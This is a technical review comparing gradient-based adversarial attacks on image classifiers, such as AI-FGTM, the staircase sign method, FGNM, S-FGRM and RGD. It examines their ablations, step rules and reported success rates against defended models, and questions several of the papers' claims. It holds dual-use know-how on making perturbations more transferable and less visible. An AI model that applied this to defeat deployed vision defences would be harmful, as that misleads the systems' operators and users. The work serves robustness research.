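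The reduction in noise comes from tanh and Adam, which together cut the mean perturbation by a quarter. The smaller blur leaves the mean unchanged, and the rising step adds back 0.25 to 0.3 levels. Tanh therefore mainly reduces the noise, while most of the improvement in transfer comes from the smaller blur and the rising step. Both of those changes could be made while keeping the sign, but the ablation does not test either of them with it.

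The tanh-only row is the closest test of the original complaint, because without Adam's division the output of tanh can vary with the size of the gradient. However, the printed formulas don't explain the row's mean perturbation of 9.14 levels. MI-FGSM divides the gradient by the sum of its absolute entries, so in an image with 268,203 pixel values the average absolute entry is about 0.000004. Tanh of such a small number is practically zero, and the image would barely change. The code must therefore have put the gradient on a scale near 1, perhaps by dividing by the average absolute entry instead of the sum. This scaling doesn't affect a sign attack, but it determines how much a tanh attack changes each pixel.

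If the average entry is 1 and λ is 1.3, the first step has these sizes, as a fraction of the full step:

| Size of the entry, relative to the average | Sign | tanh without Adam | tanh after Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 1 | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| Equal | 1 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Ten times | 1 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

Tanh without Adam keeps much of the information about gradient size that the sign discards, but adding Adam removes it through division. In the ablation, keeping this information reduced the noise by 13% and left the success rate about the same. The reduction is modest partly because the accumulated gradients grow over the iterations, so more of them fall on the flat part of the tanh curve.

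The Adam-only row is harder to interpret. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer* that taking the sign after Adam's division gives the same direction as MI-FGSM, because dividing by a positive number can't change a sign. If the Adam-only row keeps the sign, the main difference from the baseline is that the gradient is no longer normalised at each iteration. Iterations with large gradients then count for more in the total, which could explain both the 12% smaller perturbation and the slightly better transfer. If the row also drops the sign, it tests two changes at once.

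Zou and colleagues chose λ, μ₁, μ₂, the two β values and the blur width based on success rates on the four surrogates and on three defended models that are among the six in the ablation. The baseline kept its published 15 by 15 blur, so some of the gain from the smaller blur may come from tuning only one of the two attacks.

The full method did better in their other comparisons, however. With a single surrogate, it beat TI-DIM on the six defended models by 3.6 to 5.2 points on average, depending on the surrogate. When both attacks used four surrogates and Nesterov look-ahead, it raised success from 83.7% to 89.3%. Images built on Inception v3 were also closer to the originals, with a PSNR of 28.64 against 26.81 and an SSIM of 0.84 against 0.78.

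### NA-FGTM

*Efficient Adversarial Attack Based on Moment Estimation and Lookahead Gradient* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) repeats the two criticisms of the sign and proposes a similar attack, NA-FGTM. NA-FGTM also combines Adam with tanh, and always includes Nesterov look-ahead. Unlike AI-FGTM, it uses Adam's exponential moving averages, with decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999.

At the first iteration, once Adam's usual correction has removed the bias from starting at zero, the quantity inside tanh is again the sign of the gradient. Every nonzero entry therefore gives tanh(1) = 0.76. But the step size in front of tanh is different for each pixel value:

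$$\alpha_t=\frac{1.6}{\sqrt{v_{t+1}}+10^{-6}}.$$

This divides by √v a second time, so a smaller gradient gets a larger step. Taken literally, the formula would move a pixel value with a gradient of 0.01 by more than 3,000 levels, and clipping would then bring it back to the edge of the budget. Most of the image would reach that edge in one step. Hong and colleagues report much smaller perturbations than their baselines produce, so their code probably includes some scaling that the formula omits.

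Their main results use images built on four surrogates at once. The success rates below are averages over three models trained on adversarial images. VMI-FGSM is a momentum attack that corrects each gradient using gradients from nearby images. The last column adds resizing, blurring and averaging over scaled copies of the image.

| Attack | Success rate (%) | Reported perturbation | Success rate with input changes (%) |
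|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 33.2 | 15.95 | 50.1 |
| NI-FGSM | 34.1 | 16.71 | 39.5 |
| VMI-FGSM | 58.3 | 20.82 | 71.2 |
| NA-FGTM | 69.3 | 11.48 | 85.6 |

Two of the perturbation figures exceed the budget of 16, so the figures can't be mean changes in levels. Hong and colleagues call them L2 values, but a root-mean-square change can't exceed the budget either. The figures may rank the four attacks correctly, but they shouldn't be compared with AI-FGTM's 8.11.

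The success rates also suggest that the MI-FGSM baseline is weak. The attack in the last column above reaches only 50.1%, although it includes everything in TI-DIM and one more input change. Zou and colleagues used the same four surrogates, and three of their defended models have the same names as these. Against those three, their TI-DIM reached 81.8%, and AI-FGTM with the same input changes reached 88.0%. The test images were different, but the gap between the two baselines is more than 30 points. NA-FGTM's 85.6% is also slightly lower than the 88.0% for AI-FGTM, which is the older attack.

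Hong and colleagues did not compare NA-FGTM with AI-FGTM or run an ablation, so their results don't show how much tanh contributed apart from Adam and the step rule. NA-FGTM's advantage also depends on the surrogate. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, it fooled Inception v4 55.4% of the time, ahead of VMI-FGSM at 51.6%. With ResNet-101, it fell behind NI-FGSM on all three ordinary victims. On Inception v3, for example, it succeeded 58.1% of the time, compared with 63.8% for NI-FGSM.

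### Other replacements for the sign

*Sampling-based Fast Gradient Rescaling Method for Highly Transferable Adversarial Attacks* uses a different bounded curve, the sigmoid, which runs from 0 to 1. The attack takes the logarithm of each entry's absolute value and standardises the results, so that they have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the image. It then passes them through the sigmoid σ and restores the signs:

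$$\mathrm{rescale}(g)=c\;\mathrm{sign}(g)\;\sigma\!\left(\frac{\log_2|g|-\mathrm{mean}}{\mathrm{std}}\right),$$

where c sets the overall size. This does grade pixel values by the size of their gradients, from the first step onwards. If the entries are Gaussian, an entry of typical size (the geometric mean) moves by 0.50c. An entry three times larger moves by about 0.73c and one three times smaller by about 0.27c. The logarithm matters because gradient entries differ by many powers of ten. Without it, a few large entries would dominate the standardised values and most of the rest would look alike.

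Other methods divide as Adam does but don't apply a bounded curve. Yin and colleagues scaled the result to a fixed Euclidean length at each iteration and shrank the steps over time. Their first step still moves every pixel value by the same amount, about 3.1 levels at their settings. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, their average success rate on six other models was 34.8%, compared with 30.4% for MI-FGSM.

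The gain from this kind of division varies widely between experiments. *Adapting Step-size* (2023) reports that scaling the steps by averages of past gradients almost doubled I-FGSM's success on unseen models. In *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, AdaGrad raised the average success rate over seven victim models only from 13.9% to 14.8%, at a budget of 8. Replacing the sign also doesn't by itself make the noise less visible. AdaMI, the momentum version introduced in the same paper, raised MI-FGSM's average from 27.0% to 28.9%, but it also raised the FID from 30.3 to 34.6. FID compares the overall statistics of two sets of images and is lower when they are closer, so AdaMI's images were further from the originals.

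### Tests on newer models

The defended models in the AI-FGTM experiments date from 2017 to 2019. They include three Inception-type networks trained on adversarial images generated by other models, a denoiser called HGD, a defence that randomly resizes and pads its input, and the third-placed entry in the NIPS 2017 competition. Zou and colleagues also tested three defences from 2019, on which AI-FGTM raised the average success rate from 70.4% to 80.7%.

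Wang and colleagues have since tested AI-FGTM on a wider set, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Their victims include four vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and DiffPure, a defence that uses an image-generating model to clean its input. Averaged over the twelve victims, the success rates were:

| Attack | What replaces the sign | Average success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
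| MI-FGSM | Nothing | 33.1 |
| AI-FGTM | tanh after Adam | 31.0 |
| AdaMSI-FGM | Adaptive step size | 34.9 |
| VMI-FGSM | Nothing | 48.8 |
| SMI-FGRM | Sigmoid of the logarithm | 50.1 |

SMI-FGRM is the sigmoid attack with momentum. *On the Convergence of an Adaptive Momentum Method for Adversarial Attacks* (Long et al., 2024) introduces AdaMSI-FGM, which replaces the sign because sign-based methods can fail to converge even on simple convex problems.

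AI-FGTM had a lower success rate than MI-FGSM on all twelve victims, although the difference was only 0.1 points on three of them. This is less surprising given the ablation, in which shrinking the 15 by 15 blur was the largest source of improvement. Wang and colleagues tested gradient-based attacks without adding methods from other categories, such as blurring, so AI-FGTM had only tanh, Adam and the rising step. The benchmark also records only success rates, so it doesn't measure whether an attack produces less noise.

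The sigmoid attack did much better than MI-FGSM, but it also averages gradients from several randomly chosen points near the image. VMI-FGSM, which also uses nearby gradients but keeps the sign, scored only 1.3 points lower than the sigmoid attack. Most of the sigmoid attack's lead over MI-FGSM may therefore come from the extra gradients.

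## Second form of the first view: the sign turns the step in the wrong direction

Replacing the sign with tanh mainly reduced the noise. Other critics care more about the perturbation's direction. They argue that a step closer to the gradient's direction would fool other models more often, so their attacks restore some or all of the relative sizes of the gradient's components.

### The staircase

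The Staircase Sign Method of Zhang and colleagues keeps the sign but stops giving every pixel value the same step. At each iteration it ranks the gradient's entries by absolute size and divides them into K groups of equal number. The group with the smallest entries gets a weight of 1/K, the next group gets 3/K, and so on up to 2 − 1/K. If kᵢ is the group that entry i belongs to, counting from the smallest, the update is

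$$x_{t+1,i}=\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_{t,i}+\alpha\,w_i\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\big\},\qquad w_i=\frac{2k_i-1}{K}.$$

With K = 1 this is an ordinary sign step. With K = 2, the smaller half of the entries get a weight of 0.5 and the larger half 1.5, so with α = 1.6 each pixel value moves by either 0.8 or 2.4 levels. For a gradient of (0.9, −0.5, −0.1, 0.02), the sign step is (1, −1, −1, 1)α, 43° away from the gradient, and the staircase step is (1.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5)α, 21° away.

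Zhang and colleagues chose K = 64 because success rates rose with K up to about that point and then levelled off. At the first iteration, the average cosine between the step and the gradient was 0.84 with the staircase, compared with 0.64 with the sign.

This improvement is nearly automatic, because giving larger entries larger weights usually brings a step closer to the gradient. With many groups, the cosine would rise from 0.80 to 0.98 if the entries were Gaussian, and from 0.71 to 0.92 if they followed a Laplace distribution. But the staircase uses only the ranks of the entries, so an entry a hundred times the average still gets less than twice the average weight. This is why the cosine stays well below 1 on real gradients.

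The main experiments are targeted attacks with a budget of 16, run for 20 iterations. Zhang and colleagues took four ordinary networks, built each image on three of them at once and tried it on the fourth. They did this for ten existing sign attacks, with and without the weights. The weights raised the average success rate on the unseen network by 5.1 points. On defended models, including three networks trained on adversarial images, they report an average gain of 12.8 points, although the printed results average closer to 11.8. They report a gain of 8.2 points for untargeted attacks built on a single surrogate.

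The gains behind these averages vary widely with the base attack. Targeted success on the unseen ordinary network rose from 10.5% to 21.4% with diverse inputs, but only from 3.6% to 3.8% with momentum alone. In the untargeted results, the weights likewise added about 9 points to I-FGSM and less than 2 to MI-FGSM. Zhang and colleagues suggest that momentum leaves too little variety in the update direction for the weights to make much difference. Another possible reason is that momentum drives many pixel values to the edge of the budget, where they can't benefit from a larger weight.

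The method also helps on the surrogate itself. In white-box attacks on three robust networks, targeted I-FGSM succeeded 10.1% of the time with the sign and 19.9% with the staircase. These attacks don't involve transfer, so the result is fairly direct evidence that the weighted step climbs the surrogate's loss better. It's less clear whether direction alone explains the improvement, because the weights also make the step longer.

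### Does the staircase add noise?

Zhang and colleagues say that the weights keep the magnitude of the perturbation and don't make it more visible. The weights average exactly 1, so the mean change in a single step is indeed the same as before. But the Euclidean length depends on the squares of the weights. Relative to a sign step it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(\frac{2k-1}{K}\Big)^2}=\sqrt{\frac{4}{3}-\frac{1}{3K^2}},$$

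which is 1.12 for K = 2 and 1.15 for K = 64. A single unclipped step is therefore about 15% longer, and its PSNR is about 1.2 decibels lower.

This extra length accounts for some of the method's advantage. In the linear approximation, increasing the cosine from 0.64 to 0.84 multiplies the rise in loss by 1.31, and the extra length multiplies it by a further 1.15. The staircase's first step therefore raises the surrogate's loss about 1.5 times as much as the sign's does.

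After many steps, the staircase's total noise may be larger or smaller than a sign attack's, depending on how steady the gradient is. If the signs are random from one iteration to the next, the root-mean-square change after ten steps is about 5.1 levels for a sign attack and 5.8 for the staircase. If every gradient entry keeps the same sign and rank, a sign attack moves every pixel value to the 16-level limit. The staircase leaves the pixel values with the smaller half of the entries short of that limit, and clipping stops the other half there, so the mean change is 12 levels.

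Real gradients lie between these cases. Zhang and colleagues give no PSNR, SSIM or other measure of image quality, so their claim about visibility rests on the unchanged average weight and a few example pictures.

### Rescaling the raw gradient

Cheng and colleagues drop the sign altogether. Their Fast Gradient Non-sign Method, FGNM, moves along the raw gradient, after stretching it to the Euclidean length that the sign step would have had:

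$$x_{t+1}=\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_t+\alpha\,\zeta\,g_t\},\qquad \zeta=\frac{\lVert\mathrm{sign}(g_t)\rVert_2}{\lVert g_t\rVert_2}.$$

In their two-pixel example, where the gradient is (0.5, 0.1), a sign step moves both values by α and raises the loss by 0.5α + 0.1α = 0.60α. The rescaled step, with ζ = 2.77, is (1.39, 0.28)α. It has the same length as the sign step, √2 α, but raises the loss by 0.72α, a fifth more.

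The rescaled step does better only because it moves the first value by 1.39α. If α is the whole budget, as in a one-step attack, clipping reduces that move to α. The step becomes (1, 0.28)α, which still points closer to the gradient than the sign step does but is shorter. It raises the loss by only 0.53α, less than the sign step does, because its shorter length outweighs its better direction.

In an iterative attack the budget takes longer to interfere. Suppose the gradient stays at (0.5, 0.1) for ten steps, with α equal to a tenth of the budget. The total rise in loss is then:

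| After step | Sign | Rescaled gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60α | 0.72α |
| 7 | 4.20α | 5.05α |
| 8 | 4.80α | 5.22α |
| 9 | 5.40α | 5.25α |
| 10 | 6.00α | 5.28α |

The first value reaches the edge of the budget during the eighth step. After that, the rescaled attack can gain only from the second value, which it moves slowly, and the sign attack overtakes it on the ninth step. Cheng and colleagues argue, but only qualitatively, that the raw gradient keeps its advantage even with clipping. Their claim is wrong for a gradient that never changes, because the sign attack then ends at the best point in the box.

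Whether FGNM beats the sign therefore depends on how often pixel values reach the edge. Cheng and colleagues measured this with Inception v3 as the surrogate. The tenth step pushed 0.8% of values past the edge without momentum and 15.0% with it. They attribute the difference to the size of the accumulated gradients, but ζ fixes the length of the step whatever their size. The more likely cause is that momentum keeps successive steps pointing the same way, so pixel values with large gradient entries reach the edge sooner.

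### A longer step

Because clipping can spoil the fixed-length step, Cheng and colleagues also tried an adaptive version. It divides the gradient by the size of its K-th smallest entry (this K is unrelated to the number of groups in the staircase). The pixel value with that entry moves by α, values with smaller entries move less, and values with larger entries move more. A larger K gives a shorter step, with less clipping and a direction closer to the gradient's.

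Cheng and colleagues chose K = 120,000 for ordinary victims and K = 200,000 for adversarially trained ones, out of 268,203 entries. On a Gaussian gradient, the first setting makes the unclipped step about 1.7 times as long as a sign step, and the second makes it about 0.9 times as long. With a Laplace distribution, the figures are 2.4 and 1.0. An attacker using these settings would have to know which type of victim to expect. They also picked both values based on their success against the victims used in the main comparison, which may slightly overstate how well the adaptive version performs.

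The tests used the standard set-up, with four surrogates in turn. Their table of gradient directions and noise lengths allows a closer look at what changed. All rows below are averages over the four surrogates, and the last two columns describe the noise as measured for the ordinary victims. (The caption to those measurements gives K as 12,000, probably a slip for 120,000.)

| Attack | Ordinary victims (%) | Adversarially trained victims (%) | Cosine with the gradient | Length relative to the sign attack |
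|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 27.7 | 10.5 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Fixed length | 37.5 | 19.0 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Adaptive | 46.5 | 19.5 | 0.91 | 1.74 |
| MI-FGSM | 56.6 | 21.8 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Fixed length, with momentum | 55.4 | 25.2 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Adaptive, with momentum | 60.0 | 24.1 | 0.59 | 1.07 |

The best evidence for the critics is in the second row. Without momentum, the fixed-length version gains almost 10 points on ordinary victims and more than 8 on adversarially trained ones, and extra noise can't explain these gains because the noise is 10% shorter.

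The rest of the table fits their account less well. The adaptive version adds another 9 points on ordinary victims, but its direction is slightly worse than the fixed-length version's and its noise is almost twice as long. On adversarially trained victims, where K = 200,000 gives both versions a step of about the same length, they perform about equally well. With momentum, the adaptive version points further from the gradient than MI-FGSM (0.59 against 0.64) but still transfers better to ordinary victims, so direction can't be the reason in that case.

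The fixed-length version with momentum is perhaps the most interesting row for stealth. It raises the cosine from 0.64 to 0.82 and shortens the noise by 24%, while success falls by about a point on ordinary victim models and rises by three on adversarially trained ones. If those lengths hold for the finished image, its PSNR is about 2.4 decibels higher. When momentum is combined with diverse inputs, blurring and averaging over scaled copies, the fixed-length version changes success by less than a point on either type of model and shortens the noise by 19%. In these attacks, correcting the direction reduced the noise but had little effect on transfer.

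Cheng and colleagues report several different averages for their method. The abstract puts the untargeted gain at 9.5 points, while the list of contributions puts it at 11.3 on ordinary models and 7.0 on defended ones. Averaging the printed results over all five base attacks gives the following gains, in percentage points:

| Version | Ordinary victims | Adversarially trained victims |
|---|---|---|
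| Fixed length | 7.1 | 10.4 |
| Adaptive | 15.5 | 10.7 |

The 11.3 figure is the average of the two versions on ordinary victims. For targeted attacks on defended models, the abstract's gains of up to 15.1 points, and 12.7 on average, are in success rates on the surrogates. On the unseen defended models, the average gain was 7.4 points for the fixed-length version and 8.3 for the adaptive one.

### A scale for each image

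Choosing one K for a whole set of images is a crude way to set the step length. In *Adaptive Perturbation for Adversarial Attack*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) make the same criticism of the sign and also multiply the raw gradient by a scaling factor. They found that the best factor differs from image to image, so their attack includes a generator that proposes one for each image, removing the need to search by hand.

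They say this raises success rates even with a smaller perturbation, and that it can be added to almost any gradient-based attack. This is a stronger claim than Cheng and colleagues can make for their adaptive version, which transfers better than the fixed-length version on ordinary victims but adds noise. It also implies that following the gradient isn't enough. A scaling factor doesn't change a step's direction until clipping begins, so any benefit from tuning it must come from the step's length and how much of the step survives clipping.

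### Rescaling with sampling

The sigmoid attack (S-FGRM) from *Sampling-based Fast Gradient Rescaling Method for Highly Transferable Adversarial Attacks* lies between the staircase and the raw gradient. It standardises the logarithms of the gradient entries' sizes before applying the sigmoid, and the main experiments set the overall scale, c, to 2. The paper's example gradient, (0.8, 10⁻⁸), becomes (1.46, 0.54), which is 20° from the gradient, compared with 45° for the sign.

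The example favours the method. With only two entries of different size, standardising always gives +1 and −1, so (0.8, 0.79) would also become (1.46, 0.54). The rescaled step would then be 24° off, while the sign step would be less than 1° off. The rule works far better on a full-size image, but it still forces every gradient's logarithms to the same spread. The staircase discards even more, because it keeps only the order of the entries. Of these methods, only those that scale the raw gradient preserve the ratios between entries.

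On a Gaussian gradient, rescaling with c = 2 gives a cosine of about 0.93 and a step about 10% longer than the sign's. Changing c alters only the step's length until clipping begins. In the 2023 version of the paper, raising c from 2 to 5 in an attack with momentum and three input changes increased average success on ordinary victims from 84.4% to 85.8%, but reduced it on adversarially trained victims from 68.9% to 57.6%. Cheng and colleagues' two values of K similarly give a longer step for ordinary victims and a shorter one for adversarially trained victims.

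The sampling is there because rescaling is sensitive to small errors. Most gradient entries are tiny, so once their sizes matter, a slight numerical inaccuracy can change the step a good deal. S-FGRM therefore averages the gradient over several nearby points:

$$\hat g_t=\frac{1}{N+1}\sum_{i=0}^{N}\nabla_x J(x_t^{\,i},y),\qquad x_t^{\,i+1}=x_t^{\,i}+\xi_i,\qquad x_t^{\,0}=x_t,$$

where each ξᵢ is uniform random noise. Each point starts from the previous one instead of from the image, so the samples wander away in a chain. The paper calls this depth-first sampling and says it also reduces overfitting to the surrogate.

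With N = 12, every iteration needs 13 gradients, so a ten-step attack computes 130 instead of 10. Since gradients take up most of the computing time, the attack runs roughly 13 times as long. The paper criticises the staircase for the computation needed to sort the entries, which Zhang and colleagues call almost negligible next to computing a gradient. Sorting 268,203 numbers takes much less computation than 12 extra passes through a network. S-FGRM can run without the sampling, but it then loses its largest source of improvement.

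The paper's ablation separates the two parts. The first column below averages results for attacks without momentum over four surrogates, with six victims each. The second column does the same for an attack that combines momentum, diverse inputs, blurring and scaled copies. The paper doesn't report results for this attack with rescaling alone over the same runs.

| Update | Plain iteration (%) | Momentum and input changes (%) |
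|---|---|---|
| Sign | 14.7 | 75.4 |
| Rescaling | 20.5 | – |
| Sign with sampling | 37.6 | 86.6 |
| Rescaling with sampling | 49.6 | 88.6 |

When the attack has no other components, rescaling adds 5.8 points alone and 12.0 on top of sampling. In the stronger attack, sampling adds 11.2 points and rescaling adds another 2.0. The 2022 version of *Sampling-based Fast Gradient Rescaling Method for Highly Transferable Adversarial Attacks* likewise reports that rescaling contributes about 2%. In a separate comparison without sampling, S-FGRM's rule and the staircase performed about equally well.

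That earlier version raises an awkward question about the theory, because its rescaling rule is different:

$$\mathrm{rescale}(g)=\ln\!\big(1+\mathrm{minmax}(-\log_2|g|)\big),$$

where minmax stretches the values to run from 0 to 1. The minus sign reverses the order. The smallest entry gets the largest weight, ln 2 or 0.69, and the largest entry gets 0. If the code used these weights, they would turn the step further from the gradient than the plain sign does.

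Yet the 2022 rule performed much like the 2023 rule. Averaged over the four surrogates, the momentum attack with sampling fooled ordinary victims 82.6% of the time with the 2022 rule and 81.9% with the 2023 rule. On adversarially trained victims, the figures were 44.6% and 49.5%. The printed 2022 formula can't be exactly what the code did, because it leaves out the gradient's sign and would push every pixel value upwards. The minus sign may also be a misprint. But if the order was reversed, it hardly mattered on ordinary victims which entries got the larger steps, and nearly all the benefit there came from the sampling.

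### How closely to follow the surrogate

The critics disagree about how closely the step should follow the surrogate's gradient. Zhang and colleagues don't want a cosine of 1 between the two, because the victim only resembles the surrogate. They argue that a step that follows the surrogate's gradient too faithfully would overfit and move away from the victim's gradient. Cheng and colleagues treat any angle between the step and the gradient as a disadvantage, and their fixed-length step has a cosine of exactly 1 before clipping. The two groups overlap, since all five people who wrote the staircase paper also co-wrote the FGNM paper.

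The two papers include experiments similar enough to compare. Both used targeted attacks with 20 iterations and a budget of 16, built each image on three of the same four ordinary networks, and tested it on the fourth. Their results for the sign attacks agree to within 0.3 points. The table gives the average success rate on the unseen network, using Zhang and colleagues' figures for the sign attacks.

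| Base attack | Sign (%) | Staircase (%) | FGNM, fixed length (%) | FGNM, adaptive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 0.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 6.1 |
| Blurred gradient | 1.0 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 9.2 |
| Diverse inputs | 10.5 | 21.4 | 19.0 | 29.6 |
| Diverse inputs and blurred gradient | 11.6 | 23.8 | 21.1 | 32.5 |

The fixed-length step does slightly better than the staircase in the two weak attacks and 2 to 3 points worse in the two stronger ones. It should have fallen well behind if overfitting to the surrogate's gradient were a serious problem, and been well ahead if small differences in angle mattered. Its small deficit could also come from the staircase's longer steps. The adaptive version beats both by a wide margin in the stronger attacks, using a step that is longer but no better aligned with the gradient.

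There is also a gap in the argument against a cosine of 1. Let ρ be the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the victim's. A step at an angle θ to the surrogate's gradient has two parts, one along that gradient and one at right angles to it. If the part at right angles has a cosine of r with the victim's gradient, the whole step's cosine with the victim's gradient is

$$\rho\cos\theta+r\sin\theta.$$

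Here ρ is the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the victim's, and r is the cosine between the victim's gradient and the part of the step perpendicular to the surrogate's gradient. A step that follows the surrogate's gradient exactly has a cosine of ρ with the victim's. A step at a cosine of 0.84 to the surrogate's gradient does better only if r is more than about 0.3ρ. If the step turns away in a random direction, r is close to zero and the step loses about 16% of its alignment with the victim's gradient. Evening out the sizes of the entries, as the staircase does, could raise r if the two gradients match more closely in sign than in the relative sizes of their entries.

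## Second view: the sign is sound and the step rule is at fault

Attacks based on tanh, the staircase and the rescaled gradient all treat the sign as the problem. Other researchers start from the fact that the sign has outlasted most of its replacements. They look for the fault in the rules around it: when the attack clips the perturbation, and how far each step may go. (Their remedies do not all keep the sign.)

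The argument for the sign is that a nearly linear loss is highest at a corner of the box allowed by the perturbation budget, where every value has moved by the full amount. A sign attack reaches a corner quickly even when the gradient is faint, while a raw-gradient attack leaves many values well short of their limits. The loss doesn't strictly have to be linear for this argument to hold. Cross-entropy, the usual loss, is convex in a network's outputs, and a ReLU network is linear wherever the same units stay active. If one such region covered the whole box, the loss would be convex across it and would again peak at a corner.

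Experiments with plain raw-gradient steps seem to bear this out. Yang and colleagues attacked a robust model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, with a budget of 8 levels and seven steps. They tuned each attack's step size separately. PGD left 86.9% of pixel values at the edge of the budget and cut the model's accuracy to 43.19%. The same attack without the sign left 59.1% at the edge and cut accuracy only to 44.54%. (Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.)

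### A perturbation that may leave the box

Yang and colleagues blame the clipping rather than concluding that attackers need the sign. After every step, PGD brings each value back inside the budget and continues from there, so a value that overshot by a long way ends up the same as one that only just reached the edge. This affects a sign attack little, since all its steps are the same size, but it erases the differences in step size that a raw-gradient attack was supposed to use.

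Their remedy, Raw Gradient Descent or RGD, keeps a second, hidden perturbation that it never clips:

$$\text{naive raw step:}\quad \delta_{t+1}=\mathrm{clip}(\delta_t)+\alpha\,\nabla J\big(x+\mathrm{clip}(\delta_t)\big),$$

$$\text{RGD:}\quad \delta_{t+1}=\delta_t+\alpha\,\nabla J\big(x+\mathrm{clip}(\delta_t)\big).$$

RGD clips only to compute the gradient and to produce the final image, so the only extra memory it needs is for δ. Suppose the budget is 8 levels and one pixel value receives a step of +20 followed by −5. The naive attack clips the change to 8 and then reduces it to 3. RGD's unclipped value goes to 20 and then 15, so the change in the image stays at 8. If the steps are +9 and −5, the naive attack again ends at 3, but RGD ends at 4. The size of the first step therefore affects RGD's result but not the naive attack's.

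Because the hidden perturbation starts at zero, it always equals α times the sum of all gradients so far. RGD therefore accumulates gradients as momentum with μ = 1 does, but without normalising them at each iteration. The final clipping also reintroduces the sign. Wherever the hidden value lies outside the box, the final perturbation is the full budget times the sign of the summed gradient, and after seven steps this holds for 70.6% of values. The example command in Yang and colleagues' released code uses a step size of 3,000 for RGD, on a scale where the budget is 0.0314, so a value reaches the edge of the box once its summed gradient exceeds about 0.00001 in magnitude.

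| After step | Accuracy, PGD | Accuracy, naive raw | Accuracy, RGD | At the edge, PGD | At the edge, naive raw | At the edge, RGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.5 | 58.7 | 55.7 | 31.7 | 24.2 | 34.5 |
| 2 | 52.8 | 50.4 | 47.6 | 52.5 | 39.6 | 52.5 |
| 4 | 44.9 | 45.6 | 44.0 | 78.1 | 52.2 | 64.3 |
| 7 | 43.2 | 44.5 | 42.9 | 86.9 | 59.1 | 70.6 |

All figures are percentages. RGD ends with the strongest attack, at 42.88%, although it has far fewer values at the edge than PGD does.

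### What the boundary ratio explains

Yang and colleagues' measurements poorly fit their explanation that PGD outperforms naive raw steps because the sign drives values to the edge. After two steps, PGD and RGD have the same boundary ratio, 52.5%, but RGD's attack is 5 points stronger. The naive attack is also stronger than PGD at that stage, although it has fewer values at the edge.

Some of PGD's boundary ratio does not come from the gradient. PGD starts from uniform random noise, and the example command sets its step to 0.02, or 5.1 levels. From a random start, a step of that size moves 32% of values to the edge whichever way the gradient points, which matches the 31.7% in the table. If the signs were random at every step, about 40% of values would be at the edge in the long run. Steady gradients therefore contribute to the 86.9% after seven steps, but a fair part of it would appear without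 them.

The theoretical support is weak too. Yang and colleagues prove, for a network with one hidden layer and a squared-error loss, that the gain in loss from one step satisfies

$$J_{t+1}-J_t\;\le\;\frac{\sqrt2}{2}\,|w_1^{\mathsf T}|\,|w_2|\,|\delta_{t+1}-\delta_t|\,\Big(\sqrt{J_{t+1}}+\sqrt{J_t}\Big),$$

where w₁ and w₂ are the network's weights and both perturbations are the clipped ones. They read this as saying that a larger change brings a larger gain. But it is an upper bound: a small change can't bring a large gain, while a large change may bring none. A step that lowers the loss satisfies the inequality automatically, however large it is.

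From the fourth step on, the naive raw attack moves pixel values further per step than PGD does (0.0048 against 0.0032 at the seventh, on a 0–1 scale), although the explanation also requires PGD to make the larger changes in the later steps. Even so, the naive attack lowers accuracy by only 1.0 point over the last three steps, compared with 1.7 for PGD. It seems to keep moving values back and forth without getting much further.

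RGD has only a small advantage over PGD when the attacker has the model. Across 19 tests on robust models, it lowered accuracy by between 0 and 1.15 points more than PGD did, and the gap shrank as the number of steps rose from 5 to 20. Yang and colleagues also used RGD for the first two of 100 steps in a strong existing attack, which lowered the final accuracy by at most a third of a point.

### RGD on unseen models

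The differences are much larger in transfer attacks. Yang and colleagues built images on an ordinary ResNet-50 in ten steps and tried them on three ordinary and three robust victims for each dataset. These are the average success rates, in per cent:

| Dataset and budget | Ordinary: PGD | Ordinary: naive raw | Ordinary: RGD | Robust: PGD | Robust: naive raw | Robust: RGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
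| ImageNet, 8 levels | 44.9 | 24.4 | 51.2 | 20.1 | 20.6 | 20.9 |
| ImageNet, 16 levels | 64.8 | 42.6 | 72.1 | 23.7 | 27.9 | 28.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | 62.7 | 46.3 | 76.4 | 19.0 | 19.2 | 20.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 16 levels | 86.3 | 78.5 | 93.3 | 21.0 | 22.9 | 24.5 |

On ordinary victims, dropping the sign weakens the attack by 8 to 22 points without the hidden perturbation, but strengthens it by 6 to 14 points with it. On robust ImageNet victims, most of the gain comes from dropping the sign, and the hidden perturbation adds less than a point.

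Clipping can't be the only reason naive raw steps fail on ordinary victims. The fixed-length attack of Cheng and colleagues also follows the raw gradient and clips at every iteration, yet without momentum it beat the sign by almost 10 points. The difference is that it rescales every step, whereas the naive attack uses one α for all images and iterations. A network's gradient is close to zero on an image it labels very confidently, so an α that suits most images will hardly change that one. The surrogate results are consistent with this. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8, the naive attack fooled its own surrogate only 79.0% of the time, against 98.8% for PGD and 98.2% for RGD. RGD also has a single α, but it can probably use a larger one, because its running total stops strong values from jumping across the box whenever their gradient changes sign.

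The transfer experiments don't include a sign attack with momentum. PGD has no momentum, while RGD adds up the gradients from all its steps. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, which also used a ResNet-50, adding only momentum to I-FGSM and keeping the sign improved it by about 11 points. Until someone compares RGD with MI-FGSM, RGD's gain could come from dropping the sign, from the unclipped total, or from accumulation of any kind. The clipping argument also has little relevance to the standard transfer set-up, where the step is the budget divided by the number of iterations, so a sign attack never exceeds the budget.

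RGD is also not obviously stealthier. On the CIFAR-10 model, 70.6% of values change by the full 8 levels, so the mean perturbation must be at least 5.6 levels. Yang and colleagues report no measure of image quality.

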